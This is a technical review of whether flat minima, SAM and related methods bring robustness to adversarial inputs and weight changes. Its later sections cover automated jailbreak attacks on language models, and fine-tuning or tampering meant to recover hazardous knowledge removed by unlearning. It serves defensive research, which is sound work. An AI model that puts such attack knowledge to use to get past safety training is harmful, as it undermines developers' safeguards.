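A training method can appear to improve robustness just by making gradients less useful to the attacker. If SAM did this, its advantage over SGD should shrink under AutoAttack, which includes an attack that needs no gradients. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 32/255, SAM with $\rho=0.4$ led SGD by 17.1 points under PGD and 20.1 points under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, its lead was 14.8 points under PGD and 14.0 under AutoAttack. Less useful gradients therefore don't explain most of the gain.

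Zhang and colleagues ran three further attacks on CIFAR-10. FAB searches for the nearest decision boundary instead of maximising the loss, and SAM kept 57.6% accuracy against it, compared with 44.8% for SGD. StAdv shifts pixels to new positions rather than changing their colours, and accuracy against it was 54.9% for SAM and 35.2% for SGD. Pixle rearranges pixels without using gradients, and it left SAM with 14.3% and SGD with 10.0%. On CIFAR-100, a SAM network with $\rho=0.5$ kept 8.1% accuracy against Pixle, compared with 7.3% for a network adversarially trained at 8/255. Adversarial training prepares a network for small changes in colour, and moving pixels can change individual colour values by much more.

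Neither paper tests a network on perturbations made using another network, or confirms that accuracy falls to zero when the perturbation is large enough. The steep drop in accuracy between 1/255 and 2/255 suggests that it would for SAM-trained networks. The papers also don't compare networks at equal confidence, which matters because confidence affects how well PGD works.

It is clearer that SAM improves robustness than by how much. Under the Euclidean PGD attack at 32/255 on CIFAR-10, Wei and colleagues report 51.7% accuracy for SGD and 64.4% for SAM, while Zhang and colleagues report 41.5% and 58.6%. Wang and colleagues note that neither paper gives the step size of its test attack, which could explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues also list the accuracy of SAM with $\rho=0.3$ under AutoAttack as 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. The lower value fits the trend across other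 settings of $\rho$.

### Newer versions of SAM

Wang and colleagues repeated the PGD tests in 2026, using the attack settings from the earlier paper's code. For SAM with $\rho=0.4$ on CIFAR-10, they measured 55.5% accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 1/255 and 64.3% under a Euclidean limit of 32/255. On CIFAR-100, they measured 27.5% and 36.3%. All four results are within one percentage point of the original 2023 results. They did not include an SGD-trained network in this comparison, so they confirmed SAM's level of robustness but not its gain over SGD.

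Their own version, LE-SAM, fixes how much the weight step should raise the loss, instead of fixing the length of the step. For a chosen increase $\sigma$, the length is

$$\rho_t = \frac{\sigma}{\|\nabla L(w)\|+c},$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To first order, each step then raises the loss by about $\sigma$ whatever the slope. This removes the incentive to reduce the slope and leaves curvature as the main thing that training can lower. As the gradient shrinks, the step grows, so the method caps its length and reduces $\sigma$ to zero towards the end of training.

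LE-SAM beat SAM by 2.4 points at $\ell_\infty$ 1/255 on both data sets, and by less than one point under the Euclidean attack. The largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian were also smaller for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with LE-SAM than for one trained with SAM. Of these papers, this one comes closest to testing the clean-flatness claim, since Wei and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues did not measure flatness. But it compares only two training methods, using only PGD attacks, and greater confidence can also shrink the Hessian under cross-entropy.

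Zhang and colleagues tested two older variants of SAM with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. ESAM needs less computation than SAM, and ASAM scales the perturbation to the size of the weights. With $\rho=0.5$, accuracy under attack was 58.4% for plain SAM, 53.6% for ESAM and 44.2% for ASAM. Equal values of $\rho$ don't mean equally strong perturbations in ASAM and SAM, so ASAM might do better with a larger $\rho$. ASAM had the highest clean accuracy of the three, 95.7% compared with 94.5% for SAM.

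Chen and Zhou propose XSAM, which measures the loss in several directions around the current weights and moves away from the worst. It raised the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 80.9% to 81.2%. Their main experiments cover clean accuracy and machine translation, so they don't show whether a more accurate version of SAM is also more robust to attack.

### Corruptions and other natural changes

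Noise, blur and fog can change an image far more than an adversarial perturbation does, but nobody chooses them to mislead a particular network. Zhang and colleagues tested nine such corruptions at medium severity, using 1,000 images from CIFAR-10C, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, and found that plain SAM did slightly worse than SGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on corruptions (%) |
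|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 34.9 |
| Adam | 93.9 | 29.6 |
| SAM, $\rho=0.3$ | 95.4 | 32.6 |
| ASAM, $\rho=0.3$ | 95.4 | 36.7 |
| ESAM, $\rho=0.3$ | 95.2 | 36.3 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 84.5 | 15.7 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean 128/255 | 89.2 | 23.1 |

SAM's average was one to three points below SGD's at all four values of $\rho$ tested. With only 1,000 images, these differences could be noise, and so could the advantage of just under two points for ASAM and ESAM.

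Zhang and colleagues conclude that SAM handles corruptions much better than adversarial training does, but their figures for adversarial training are hard to believe. The $\ell_\infty$-trained network classified 84.5% of clean images correctly, but only 16.1% after a change in brightness and 16.7% after JPEG compression, when guessing would give 10%. Yet it still classified about 80% correctly under adversarial attacks with small perturbation limits. Such low accuracy on every corruption looks more like a fault in the test, such as images in the wrong format, than a real weakness. The same fault could affect the other rows, so the table is poor evidence about any of these methods.

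Wang and colleagues studied a different natural change, in which a network trains on one kind of image and then classifies others. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, average accuracy was 54.8% with a strong baseline, 55.7% with SAM and 57.9% with LE-SAM. On VLCS, which combines four collections of photographs, it was 50.8%, 52.6% and 53.5%, respectively. SAM's gains of one to two points are similar to its gains in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, and far smaller than its gains against small adversarial perturbations.

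## Networks that are flat but not robust, and robust but not flat

SAM changes a network's flatness by retraining it, which also changes its features and its decision boundary. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a positive constant is a simpler way to change flatness. If that layer has no bias, every predicted label stays the same, and so does the distance from each input to the nearest input that the network labels differently.

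### Confidence without robustness

Take a logistic classifier with the loss $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = y\,w\cdot x$ is the score in favour of the correct label. The probability of that label is $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The Hessian with respect to $w$ is $\sigma(z)\sigma(-z)\,xx^{\top}$, and multiplying its trace by $\|w\|^2$ gives the relative sharpness. If $w$ is parallel to $x$, then $\|w\|\|x\| = |z|$ and

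$$\kappa = z^2\,\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z).$$

The table also shows how much the loss rises under the worst weight change that is half as long as $w$. This change halves $z$.

| Score $z$ | Probability of correct label | Relative sharpness $\kappa$ | Rise in loss, worst 50% weight change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 0.0067 |

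The sharpness $\kappa$ peaks at about 0.44, where $z$ is 2.4 and the classifier is 92% confident. Multiplying $w$ by 5 takes $z$ from 2 to 10 and lowers $\kappa$ by a factor of 93. But the decision boundary stays at $w\cdot x = 0$, and the shortest perturbation that reaches it has length $\|x\|$ in every row. Dividing the larger $w$ by 5 reverses the change, which makes the classifier much sharper but no easier to attack.

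Suppose there are ten classes and the nine wrong ones share the remaining probability equally. Raising the top probability from 0.9 to 0.999 then cuts the uncertainty term $\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j)$ from 0.189 to 0.0020, a factor of about 95. If the network becomes more confident by scaling up its last layer, $\|w\|^2$ grows by a factor of 4.3, but relative sharpness still falls by a factor of 22.

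### Scaling a trained network

Walter and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 and three other architectures trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They multiplied the last layer by factors $s$ from 0.25 to 50, without retraining. They then measured each scaled network's loss along attack paths computed for the original network. The attack was very weak, with 25 steps of 0.001 and a total Euclidean length of at most 0.025. The original ResNet-18 still classified 90.33% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly under this attack.

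Larger factors made the loss rise less, and for the largest it hardly rose on most images. On individual paths, the loss of a network with $s = 0.5$ rose from the first step. At $s = 50$, the loss stayed almost constant for much of the path and then rose sharply. Walter and colleagues describe these flat stretches as basins, whose width differs from image to image.

The logistic loss reproduces both the basins and their sudden edges. Suppose an image starts with a score gap $z$ of 5 in the original network, and the gap shrinks steadily to zero as the attack approaches the decision boundary. If the scores are scaled by $s$, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-sz})$. It stays below 0.1 for the first 10% of the distance to the boundary at $s = 0.5$, for 55% at $s = 1$, for 95% at $s = 10$ and for 99% at $s = 50$. Past the boundary, it rises by about $s$ for each point by which the gap worsens. Increasing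 $s$ therefore extends the basin towards the decision boundary but not past it, and does not move the boundary.

Sharpness is more informative for comparing images within a single unscaled network. Walter and colleagues found that images with lower sharpness tended to have wider basins, although the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Because all these images share the same last layer, one with lower sharpness usually has a larger gap between its scores, and an attacker often has to change the image more to close a larger gap. This is no reason to expect the flatter of two networks to be more robust.

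A second experiment shows that comparisons between networks can be badly misleading. Walter and colleagues attacked scaled copies of a ResNet-18 with ten steps of PGD at 8/255, this time computing the attack separately for each copy. Robust accuracy rose from 0% at $s = 1$ to 93% at $s = 100$, the same as clean accuracy. Yet all the scaled copies also misclassified the adversarial images found at $s = 1$, as they must if scaling doesn't change the predicted labels.

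The attack failed because of the rounding problem that Croce and Hein had identified. With two classes, scaling multiplies the input gradient by a positive number, and PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so in exact arithmetic it would follow the same path at every $s$. But in the usual 32-bit arithmetic, the gradient rounds to zero once the score gap exceeds about 103. At $s = 100$, an original gap slightly above 1 is enough. The correlation between sharpness and measured robust accuracy therefore mostly reflects how often the attack breaks down. Walter and colleagues take it as evidence that flatness in the last layer carries over to the input, though they also warn that the scaled networks are not truly robust.

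### Flat regions around wrong answers

Walter and colleagues also tracked relative sharpness during a PGD attack at 8/255 on the unscaled network. It rose quickly to a peak, then fell almost to zero while the loss climbed. The peak occurs at the decision boundary, where the network assigns similar probabilities to two labels. Beyond the boundary, the network assigns high probability to the wrong label, and relative sharpness does not depend on which label is correct. Walter and colleagues had named these flat regions beyond the boundary the "Uncanny Valley" in 2024.

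The finding refutes the idea that flatness indicates correct predictions. The local bound on the rise of the loss still holds, but it includes a gradient term, which is large for a confident mistake. The gradient of the loss against the correct label, taken with respect to the scores, is $\hat y - y$, and its length approaches $\sqrt 2$ when the network is certain of a wrong class. The loss there is steep but has almost no curvature. Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish in these valleys, which is therefore not true of this loss.

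In the logistic example, the worst 50% weight change raises the loss by only 0.072 at $z = 5$, but by 2.49 at $z = -5$, where the classifier is equally confident and wrong. A worst-case measure over a finite distance therefore detects confident mistakes, provided one knows the correct label. Averaging over opposite weight changes removes this difference. Halving the weights and increasing them by half raise the loss by an average of 0.033 at both values of $z$, because the slopes cancel.

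Very low sharpness can indicate that an input has been attacked. In a preliminary test with a WideResNet-28-4 on CIFAR-10, Walter and colleagues used a single sharpness threshold to distinguish clean images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy. An attacker who knows about the threshold could probably evade it by stopping the attack once the network's confidence in the wrong label roughly matched its usual confidence in the right one.

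### Why correcting for scale is not enough

Rescaling the layers also changes flatness without changing robustness. An earlier study had linked large Hessian eigenvalues to poor adversarial robustness, and Stutz and colleagues tested that link on their adversarially trained baseline. Its largest eigenvalue was 1,990. This fell to 505 when they scaled the network up by a factor of 2 and rose to 7,936 when they scaled it down by the same factor, while robustness stayed the same. Both changes are close to the fourfold change expected when weights double or halve without affecting the outputs. They also found no correlation between the largest eigenvalue and robustness across their networks.

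Limiting the weight change in each layer to a fraction of that layer's norm avoids this problem. Loss curves plotted on that scale coincide for the original and scaled networks. Relative sharpness also avoids the problem.

Neither correction removes the effect of confidence, because scaling the last layer alone changes the outputs. The last column of the table above uses a relative weight change, but its values still fall from 0.19 to 0.0067 as confidence grows.

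Walter and colleagues try to prove that this happens for a broad family of measures. Their lemma covers any sharpness score that is at most a constant times

$$(1+\|w\|)^a\,(1+\|H\|)^b,$$

and states that the score goes to zero as the last layer grows. But this expression does not go to zero when $H$ does, so even a constant score satisfies the condition. The proof needs $\|H\|^b$, with $b > 0$, in place of the second factor. With that change, the argument is sound as long as the Hessian in question does shrink exponentially. On a correctly classified example, the Hessian shrinks exponentially with the score gap, while the weight norm grows only in proportion to the scale.

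A second lemma extends the result to other losses, including squared error on the probabilities. Walter and colleagues list label smoothing as an exception because it violates an assumption in their proof. The result still holds for it, however. If $q_j$ are the smoothed labels and $z_j$ the scores, the loss is

$$-\sum_j q_j\ln\hat y_j = \ln\sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_j q_jz_j.$$

The last sum is linear in the scores, so the second derivatives are the same as for ordinary cross-entropy and also vanish at high confidence. But label smoothing penalizes extreme confidence, so training is less likely to produce it.

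One way to remove the effect is to measure changes of label instead of changes in loss. For a linear classifier, the smallest weight change that flips the label, as a fraction of $\|w\|$, is

$$\frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|\,\|x\|}.$$

The smallest input change that flips the label, as a fraction of $\|x\|$, has the same expression. Scaling $w$ changes neither quantity, so for this classifier robustness to weight changes and robustness to input changes are equal. This equality does not carry over to deep networks, but a measure based on label changes would at least not improve when a network's scores are simply scaled up.

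### Flatness from confidence during training

Multiplying the last layer by 50 is artificial. Its effect would matter more if methods that seek flat minima also lowered sharpness by changing the network's confidence during training. Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM* after finding that SAM made language models worse at predicting text.

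They split the Hessian of the loss into two parts:

$$H = \frac1n\sum_i J_i^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(\hat y_i)-\hat y_i\hat y_i^{\top}\big)J_i \;+\; H_F.$$

Here $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the scores on example $i$ with respect to the weights, and $H_F$ is the contribution from the scores' second derivatives. The matrix in brackets is the one that makes relative sharpness depend on confidence. A network can therefore lower the first part by becoming overconfident, whether its predictions are right or wrong.

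To first order, SAM adds a penalty of $\rho\|\nabla L\|$ to the loss. The gradient of this penalty is $\rho H$ times the normalised loss gradient, so it splits into two components, one from each part of $H$. Singh and colleagues measured both components while training transformers with AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. In image classifiers, the components soon became comparable in size. In language models, the component from the first part was much larger after the first few steps. The two also tended to point in opposing directions, so reducing sharpness through one component could increase it through the other.

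Singh and colleagues then designed Functional-SAM, which drops the dominant component. It computes the derivatives of the scores at the perturbed weights but keeps the prediction errors from the original weights. They also tried "preconditioning", which adjusts the weight perturbation using AdamW's statistics. The table shows results for a model with 23.9 million weights, excluding word embeddings.

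| Method | Loss on new text | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| Preconditioned Functional-SAM | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |

SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue to about a quarter of AdamW's, but its loss on new text was 0.02 higher. That difference is small, but Singh and colleagues report that repeated runs vary by far less. SAM's loss was also 0.01 higher at three other model sizes.

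These results show that training can flatten a minimum without improving the network, which is the training counterpart of Walter and colleagues' scaling experiment. The evidence that overconfidence is the cause is less direct, because it comes from the formula and the relative size of the two components, and the table does not report confidence. Functional-SAM also reduced the trace of the first part, from 4,745 to 2,504, so a reduction there is not always spurious. Singh and colleagues evaluated the networks by their loss on new text, which does not show how Functional-SAM affects adversarial robustness.

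The effect may be weaker in image classifiers, where the two components are more balanced. That would fit the finding that SAM made image classifiers somewhat more robust to very small attacks. Functional-SAM is also a step towards the notion of flatness that Walter and colleagues ask for, which separates the stability of the learned features from the confidence of the final classifier.

### Robust networks with sharp losses

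Walter and colleagues found the opposite mismatch when they repeated their basin experiment on a ResNet-18 that they had trained adversarially at 8/255. Its Hessian trace was about 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network, so the more robust network was slightly sharper. They attribute the difference mainly to the robust network's lower confidence. Its basins were still much wider. They report a width ratio of 20, but that is the ratio of the lengths of the two attacks they used, 0.5 and 0.025, so it is not a precise comparison.

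Those figures concern the clean loss. The robust loss has a further source of curvature, because the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. For a logistic classifier and an attack of Euclidean length up to $\varepsilon$, the score under attack is $m = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|$. With $\hat w = w/\|w\|$ and $u = yx - \varepsilon\hat w$, differentiating the robust loss twice gives

$$\sigma(m)\sigma(-m)\,uu^{\top} + \sigma(-m)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|w\|}\big(I-\hat w\hat w^{\top}\big).$$

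The clean loss lacks the second term. If $w$ rotates, the attack rotates with it, so the loss rises in every direction perpendicular to $w$.

That term can be very large in a robust classifier. Suppose the input has 784 pixels and length 1, $w$ is parallel to it with length 10, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The decision boundary is at a distance of 1, so no permitted attack can change the label. The relative sharpness is 0.0045 for the clean loss, the value for $z = 10$ in the first table, but about 26 for the robust loss, nearly all of it from the second term. Whether this classifier counts as flat therefore depends on which loss one uses.

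*Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* concludes from this second term that the curvature of the robust loss is proportional to the size of the perturbation. But the proof assumes that the gradient is zero for each training example separately. In the paper's equations, this is possible only if the perturbation moves the input to the origin, leaving nothing to classify. The general formula above doesn't need that assumption. For fixed weights, its second term grows with $\varepsilon$, both directly and because a stronger attack raises the probability of error $\sigma(-m)$.

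The paper also reports that stronger adversarial training sharpened the loss in experiments with logistic regression on two MNIST digits and with a ResNet-18. Random noise sharpened the logistic model's loss much less. Unlike an attack, random noise does not change direction as the weights change to keep increasing the loss.

In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) measured Hessian eigenvalues and likewise found sharper minima of the robust loss at larger attack limits. Their main experiments used LeNet on MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Hessian eigenvalues depend on the scale of the weights, so these measurements do not show how much of the increase would remain after correcting for scale. Still, a network trained at a larger limit can resist larger attacks while being sharper on the robust loss it was trained on.

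They also point to an effect that the Hessian cannot capture. The worst perturbation may jump from one part of the permitted ball to another after a tiny weight change, which leaves a kink in the robust loss. In their one-dimensional example, the input is 1 and the loss is $\ln(1+e^{\theta x})$, with a single weight $\theta$. The attacker raises $x$ when $\theta$ is positive and lowers it when $\theta$ is negative, so the robust loss is

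$$\ln\big(1+e^{\theta+\varepsilon|\theta|}\big).$$

At $\theta = 0$, the slope of the loss is $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ on the left and $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ on the right. For $\varepsilon = 0.6$, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so training can still lower the loss by making $\theta$ negative. For $\varepsilon = 1.2$, they are $-0.1$ and 1.1, so the minimum is at zero, where the classifier ignores its input. The gradient does not shrink to zero as the weight approaches this minimum, and the second derivative does not exist there. Flatness can still be measured at the minimum by perturbing the weights by a finite amount.

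### Networks hardened against weight faults

Engineers sometimes need robustness to weight changes for its own sake. Memory chips running at low voltage can flip bits, compression rounds the weights, and an attacker with access to the hardware may alter them. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds the effect of such changes on a network's margin, the difference between its scores for two classes.

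Let every weight in layer $N$ of an $L$-layer network change by up to $\nu$. Each unit in that layer then changes by at most $\nu\|h^{N-1}\|_1$, where $h^{N-1}$ contains the activations entering the layer and $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up absolute values. Write $R_k$ for the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any single unit in layer $k$. Each later layer can enlarge the change by at most $R_k$, so the margin between classes $i$ and $j$ changes by at most

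$$\nu\,\|h^{N-1}\|_1\left(\prod_{k=N+1}^{L-1}R_k\right)\|w_i-w_j\|_1,$$

where $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the last-layer weights for the two classes. For a fault in the last layer itself, the limit is $2\nu\|h^{L-1}\|_1$.

A network can be well protected against faults in its weights and still be easy to attack through its inputs. Suppose the margin is 2 and the activations entering the last layer add up to 100. No fault smaller than 0.01 per weight in that layer can change the label. Multiplying the layer's weights by 10 raises the margin to 20 and the tolerated fault to 0.1, but leaves the smallest adversarial input perturbation unchanged. If the faults are proportional to the weights, as rounding errors often are, scaling the weights gives no added protection.

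Robustness to input attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to weight faults. In any adversarially trained ReLU network, dividing the last hidden layer's weights and biases by 10 and multiplying the final layer's weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged, so robustness to input changes is also unchanged. But a fault of a given size in that hidden layer has ten times the effect on the outputs. The ordinary Hessian's dependence on scale is therefore not a defect when faults have a fixed size, because rescaling changes how much damage they cause.

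Tsai and colleagues use their bounds to design a training loss and report better robustness to weight perturbations. They consider the worst weight change for each example, whereas AWP uses one weight change per batch and aims at robustness to inputs. Tests against weight faults show only how robust such a network is to changes in its weights. Measuring its robustness to input perturbations would require a strong input attack.

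### Changing weights and inputs together

The same argument gives a bound for input changes. If an attacker moves each input value by up to $\varepsilon$, the margin changes by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\prod_{k=1}^{L-1}R_k\right)\|w_i-w_j\|_1.$$

A fault in the first layer has the same bound, except that $\nu\|x\|_1$ replaces $\varepsilon R_1$. Large weights in later layers can therefore amplify both kinds of perturbation, and reducing those weights lowers both bounds. But reducing them may also shrink the margin, so the label is better protected only if the bound falls faster than the margin.

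When weights and inputs change at the same time, their effects can compound. For one linear unit with $d$ inputs, the change in output is

$$(w+v)\cdot(x+\delta) - w\cdot x = w\cdot\delta + v\cdot x + v\cdot\delta.$$

If each entry of $\delta$ is at most $\varepsilon$ in size and each entry of $v$ at most $\nu$, the total change is at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_1 + \nu\|x\|_1 + d\varepsilon\nu$. The last term arises only when both the input and the weights change. For CIFAR-10 pixels averaging 0.5 and an attack of size $8/255$, it is about 6% of the weight-change term $\nu\|x\|_1$.

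In a deep network, this repeats at every layer. Let $e_k$ be the largest change in any activation of layer $k$, $n_k$ the number of units in it, and $\nu_k$ the limit on changes to its weights. For ReLU layers,

$$e_k \le R_k\,e_{k-1} + \nu_k\big(\|h^{k-1}\|_1 + n_{k-1}e_{k-1}\big).$$

The recursion starts with $e_0 = \varepsilon$, where $n_0$ is the number of input values and $h^0$ is the input. Each layer amplifies the error it receives and adds its own. The changed weights also act on the incoming error, so a weight fault can cause more error on an attacked image than on a clean one.

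Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, treat the two kinds of sensitivity side by side. One constant, $L_{\mathrm{inp}}$, limits how much the scores change with the input. Another, $L_{\mathrm{par},\nu}$, limits how much they change with the weights when an attacker has already moved the input by up to $\nu$. Write $f(x;w)$ for the vector of scores. Adding the two effects gives a joint bound:

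$$\|f(x+\delta;w+v)-f(x;w)\| \le L_{\mathrm{par},\nu}\|v\| + L_{\mathrm{inp}}\|\delta\|.$$

For a linear classifier whose inputs have length at most 1, $L_{\mathrm{par},\nu}$ is $1+\nu$, so the attack makes the scores only slightly more sensitive to weight changes. In a deep network, both constants usually come from products of layer norms, which can be very loose bounds.

Muthukumar and Sulam tighten these bounds by using the fact that many ReLUs are off for any given input. If a unit is far enough below zero, no small perturbation can switch it on, so the norms can be calculated without it. In a two-layer network they trained on MNIST, at most half the units in each layer were active on any test image. The resulting constants for input sensitivity were typically two to three times smaller than the global ones, which, for the same margin, guarantees the label over a distance two to three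 times as long. The guarantee weakens as the perturbation grows, because more units can then switch on.

However, a network with large layer norms is not necessarily fragile. Walter and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Liang and Huang showing that a network with a large global Lipschitz constant can still have small local ones.

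## Language models: resistance to weight changes and to hostile prompts

Most of the experiments so far used image classifiers, whose inputs can change by tiny amounts. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest possible change is to replace, add or remove one token. The weight changes that matter are also different. The main concern is fine-tuning, in which someone with access to the weights trains the model further, for example to restore abilities that its developers tried to remove.

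### What counts as a small change

A language model's first layer looks up each token's embedding, a vector stored as a row of a weight matrix. Replacing one token with another, as an attacker might, has the same effect as overwriting the first token's row with the second's, so the first-layer identity still holds. Whether that weight change counts as small depends on how it is measured. If all embeddings are equally long and perpendicular to each other, the row must change by 141% of its length, whereas the matching weight change in the CIFAR-10 example was at most 6.3%. Relative to the Frobenius norm of a whole matrix with 32,000 rows, however, the change is only about 0.8%.

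Overwriting a token's embedding row also changes every occurrence of that token, so it cannot reproduce an attack that replaces only one. Many hostile prompts add text instead of replacing it, which gives the later layers extra positions that no change to the embedding matrix can create.

Researchers can still study small perturbations by adding them directly to the embeddings or to later activations. The result may not correspond to any real text, so someone who can only type prompts may be unable to produce it. Researchers can also define closeness by meaning. In *Beyond Magic Words*, Wan, Fu and colleagues (2026) search for prompts that still work when reworded, by minimising a "textual sharpness gap" defined over paraphrases. They report that these prompts keep their accuracy under rewording better than prompts chosen for accuracy alone. This sharpness concerns changes to the input, so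 it is not evidence about flatness in weight space.

### Sharpness during an attack on a prompt

Walter and colleagues (2024) tracked relative sharpness while attacking three language models, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Guanaco-7B, which have about seven billion weights each. They ran an automated attack for 100 iterations on each model for each of 100 harmful requests. In image classifiers, sharpness had peaked at the decision boundary and then fallen almost to zero. Vicuna's average sharpness also rose and then fell, but slowly. The pattern was weaker for Guanaco, and Llama 2 stayed in comparatively sharp regions throughout. For each model they also show individual prompts with a clearer rise and fall, but these are selected examples.

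They attribute the difference to discrete inputs and weak current attacks, and expect stronger attacks to reach flatter regions. They also liken the models' safety training to adversarial training, but the comparison is loose because a model can learn to refuse harmful requests without training on attacks.

The formula for relative sharpness suggests another reason, because sharpness approaches zero only when the model is almost certain of the next token. Attacks on images often end in near-certainty about a wrong label, but the attack on a language model is only meant to make one particular reply more likely, and other replies can remain plausible. If the model gives the target token a probability of 60% and one alternative 40%, the uncertainty term is still 0.48.

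Confidence may therefore explain both results, even though the paths look different. The signs of an attack also differ. Very low sharpness was a sign of an attacked image, whereas Walter and colleagues suggest that hostile prompts might be detectable because most of them lie in sharp regions, though they did not test this.

### Unlearning that withstands further training

Unlearning tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model without harming the rest. It uses a "forget set" of texts to unlearn and a "retain set" of other texts. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is low when the model has lost the unwanted knowledge, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is low when it still handles other text well. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply SAM to the forget loss alone:

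$$\min_w\;\Big[\max_{\|v\|\le\rho}\ell_f(w+v)\Big]+\lambda\,\ell_r(w).$$

The weight perturbation $v$ represents an attempt to relearn the knowledge by fine-tuning, and $\lambda$ scales the retain loss. The method aims to flatten the forget loss, whereas the earlier sections dealt with the clean loss and the robust loss.

Their main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta and the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The baseline, negative preference optimisation (NPO), treats the forget texts as examples of what not to produce. After unlearning, they fine-tuned each model on a few forget texts. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five random draws of those texts. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, before this fine-tuning.

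| Unlearning method | Before relearning | 20 texts, one pass | 60 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| With SAM | 26 | 30 | 55 | 41 | 42 |
| With random weight perturbations | 26 | 35 | 59 | 58 | 41 |
| With curvature penalty | 25 | 38 | 57 | 48 | 43 |
| With gradient penalty | 27 | 39 | 57 | 57 | 45 |
| With weight averaging | 26 | 31 | 60 | 57 | 46 |

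SAM slows relearning but does not prevent it. Weight averaging did almost as well after one relearning pass over 20 texts, but lost most of its advantage with more relearning. SAM's benefit also depends on the unlearning method. With gradient difference, which directly trains the model to do badly on the forget set and well on the retain set, accuracy after one relearning pass over 20 texts was 35% with SAM and 55% without it. With RMU, which disrupts the model's activations on the forget texts, accuracy was 58% with SAM and 61% without it. Fan and colleagues point out that RMU updates only three of the model's 32 layers, while fine-tuning can change all of them.

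They also tested models that had unlearned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. On a measure of verbatim reproduction, the news model scored 56.6 after relearning if it had unlearned the text with NPO and 51.5 if it had used SAM, compared with 58.3 before unlearning. The books model scored 67.5 with NPO and 58.4 with SAM, compared with 99.6 before unlearning.

The SAM results used $\rho=0.01$. Raising $\rho$ to 0.1 further lowered the books score after relearning, to 53.0, but the score for knowledge the model should have kept fell from 35.5 to 23.9. The harm from a large $\rho$ was to this retained knowledge, since the paper's results show complete forgetting before relearning at every $\rho$ tested. The paper instead attributes the harm to less effective forgetting.

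Fan and colleagues then attacked the Zephyr models with automatically generated hostile prompts. The attack recovered a substantial part of the unlearned knowledge from the NPO model, but none from the models trained with SAM or random weight perturbations. This is the most direct evidence here that perturbing the weights during training can help against hostile inputs, although it comes from one kind of attack on one base model.

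Their explanation relies on comparing each unlearned model's output probabilities with the original model's, token by token, rather than on translating input changes into weight changes. Under attack, the first few tokens of the NPO model's replies stayed close to the original model's, while smoothing made them differ more. SAM may therefore help by changing more of the reply, which would protect against hostile prompts even if SAM did not make the model less sensitive to small input changes.

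### Predicting the success of hostile prompts

If resistance to weight changes and resistance to hostile prompts go together, testing one should give information about the other. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on 65 unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made up of eight checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods and one published model. Five attacks changed only the prompt. Another six, which they call model tampering, perturbed the embeddings or later activations, pruned weights, or fine-tuned the model in one of three ways. Perturbing embeddings or activations leaves the weights fixed, so in this report's terms those two attacks are closer to input perturbations.

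The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of each method's best checkpoint on the biology part of WMDP. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of long answers.

| Unlearning method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 25 | 27 | 67 | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 0.68 |
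| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 | 0.71 |
| Representation noising | 29 | 30 | 65 | 0.71 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24 | 38 | 71 | 0.76 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 0.76 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28 | 29 | 36 | 0.12 |
| PullBack & proJect | 31 | 32 | 64 | 0.78 |

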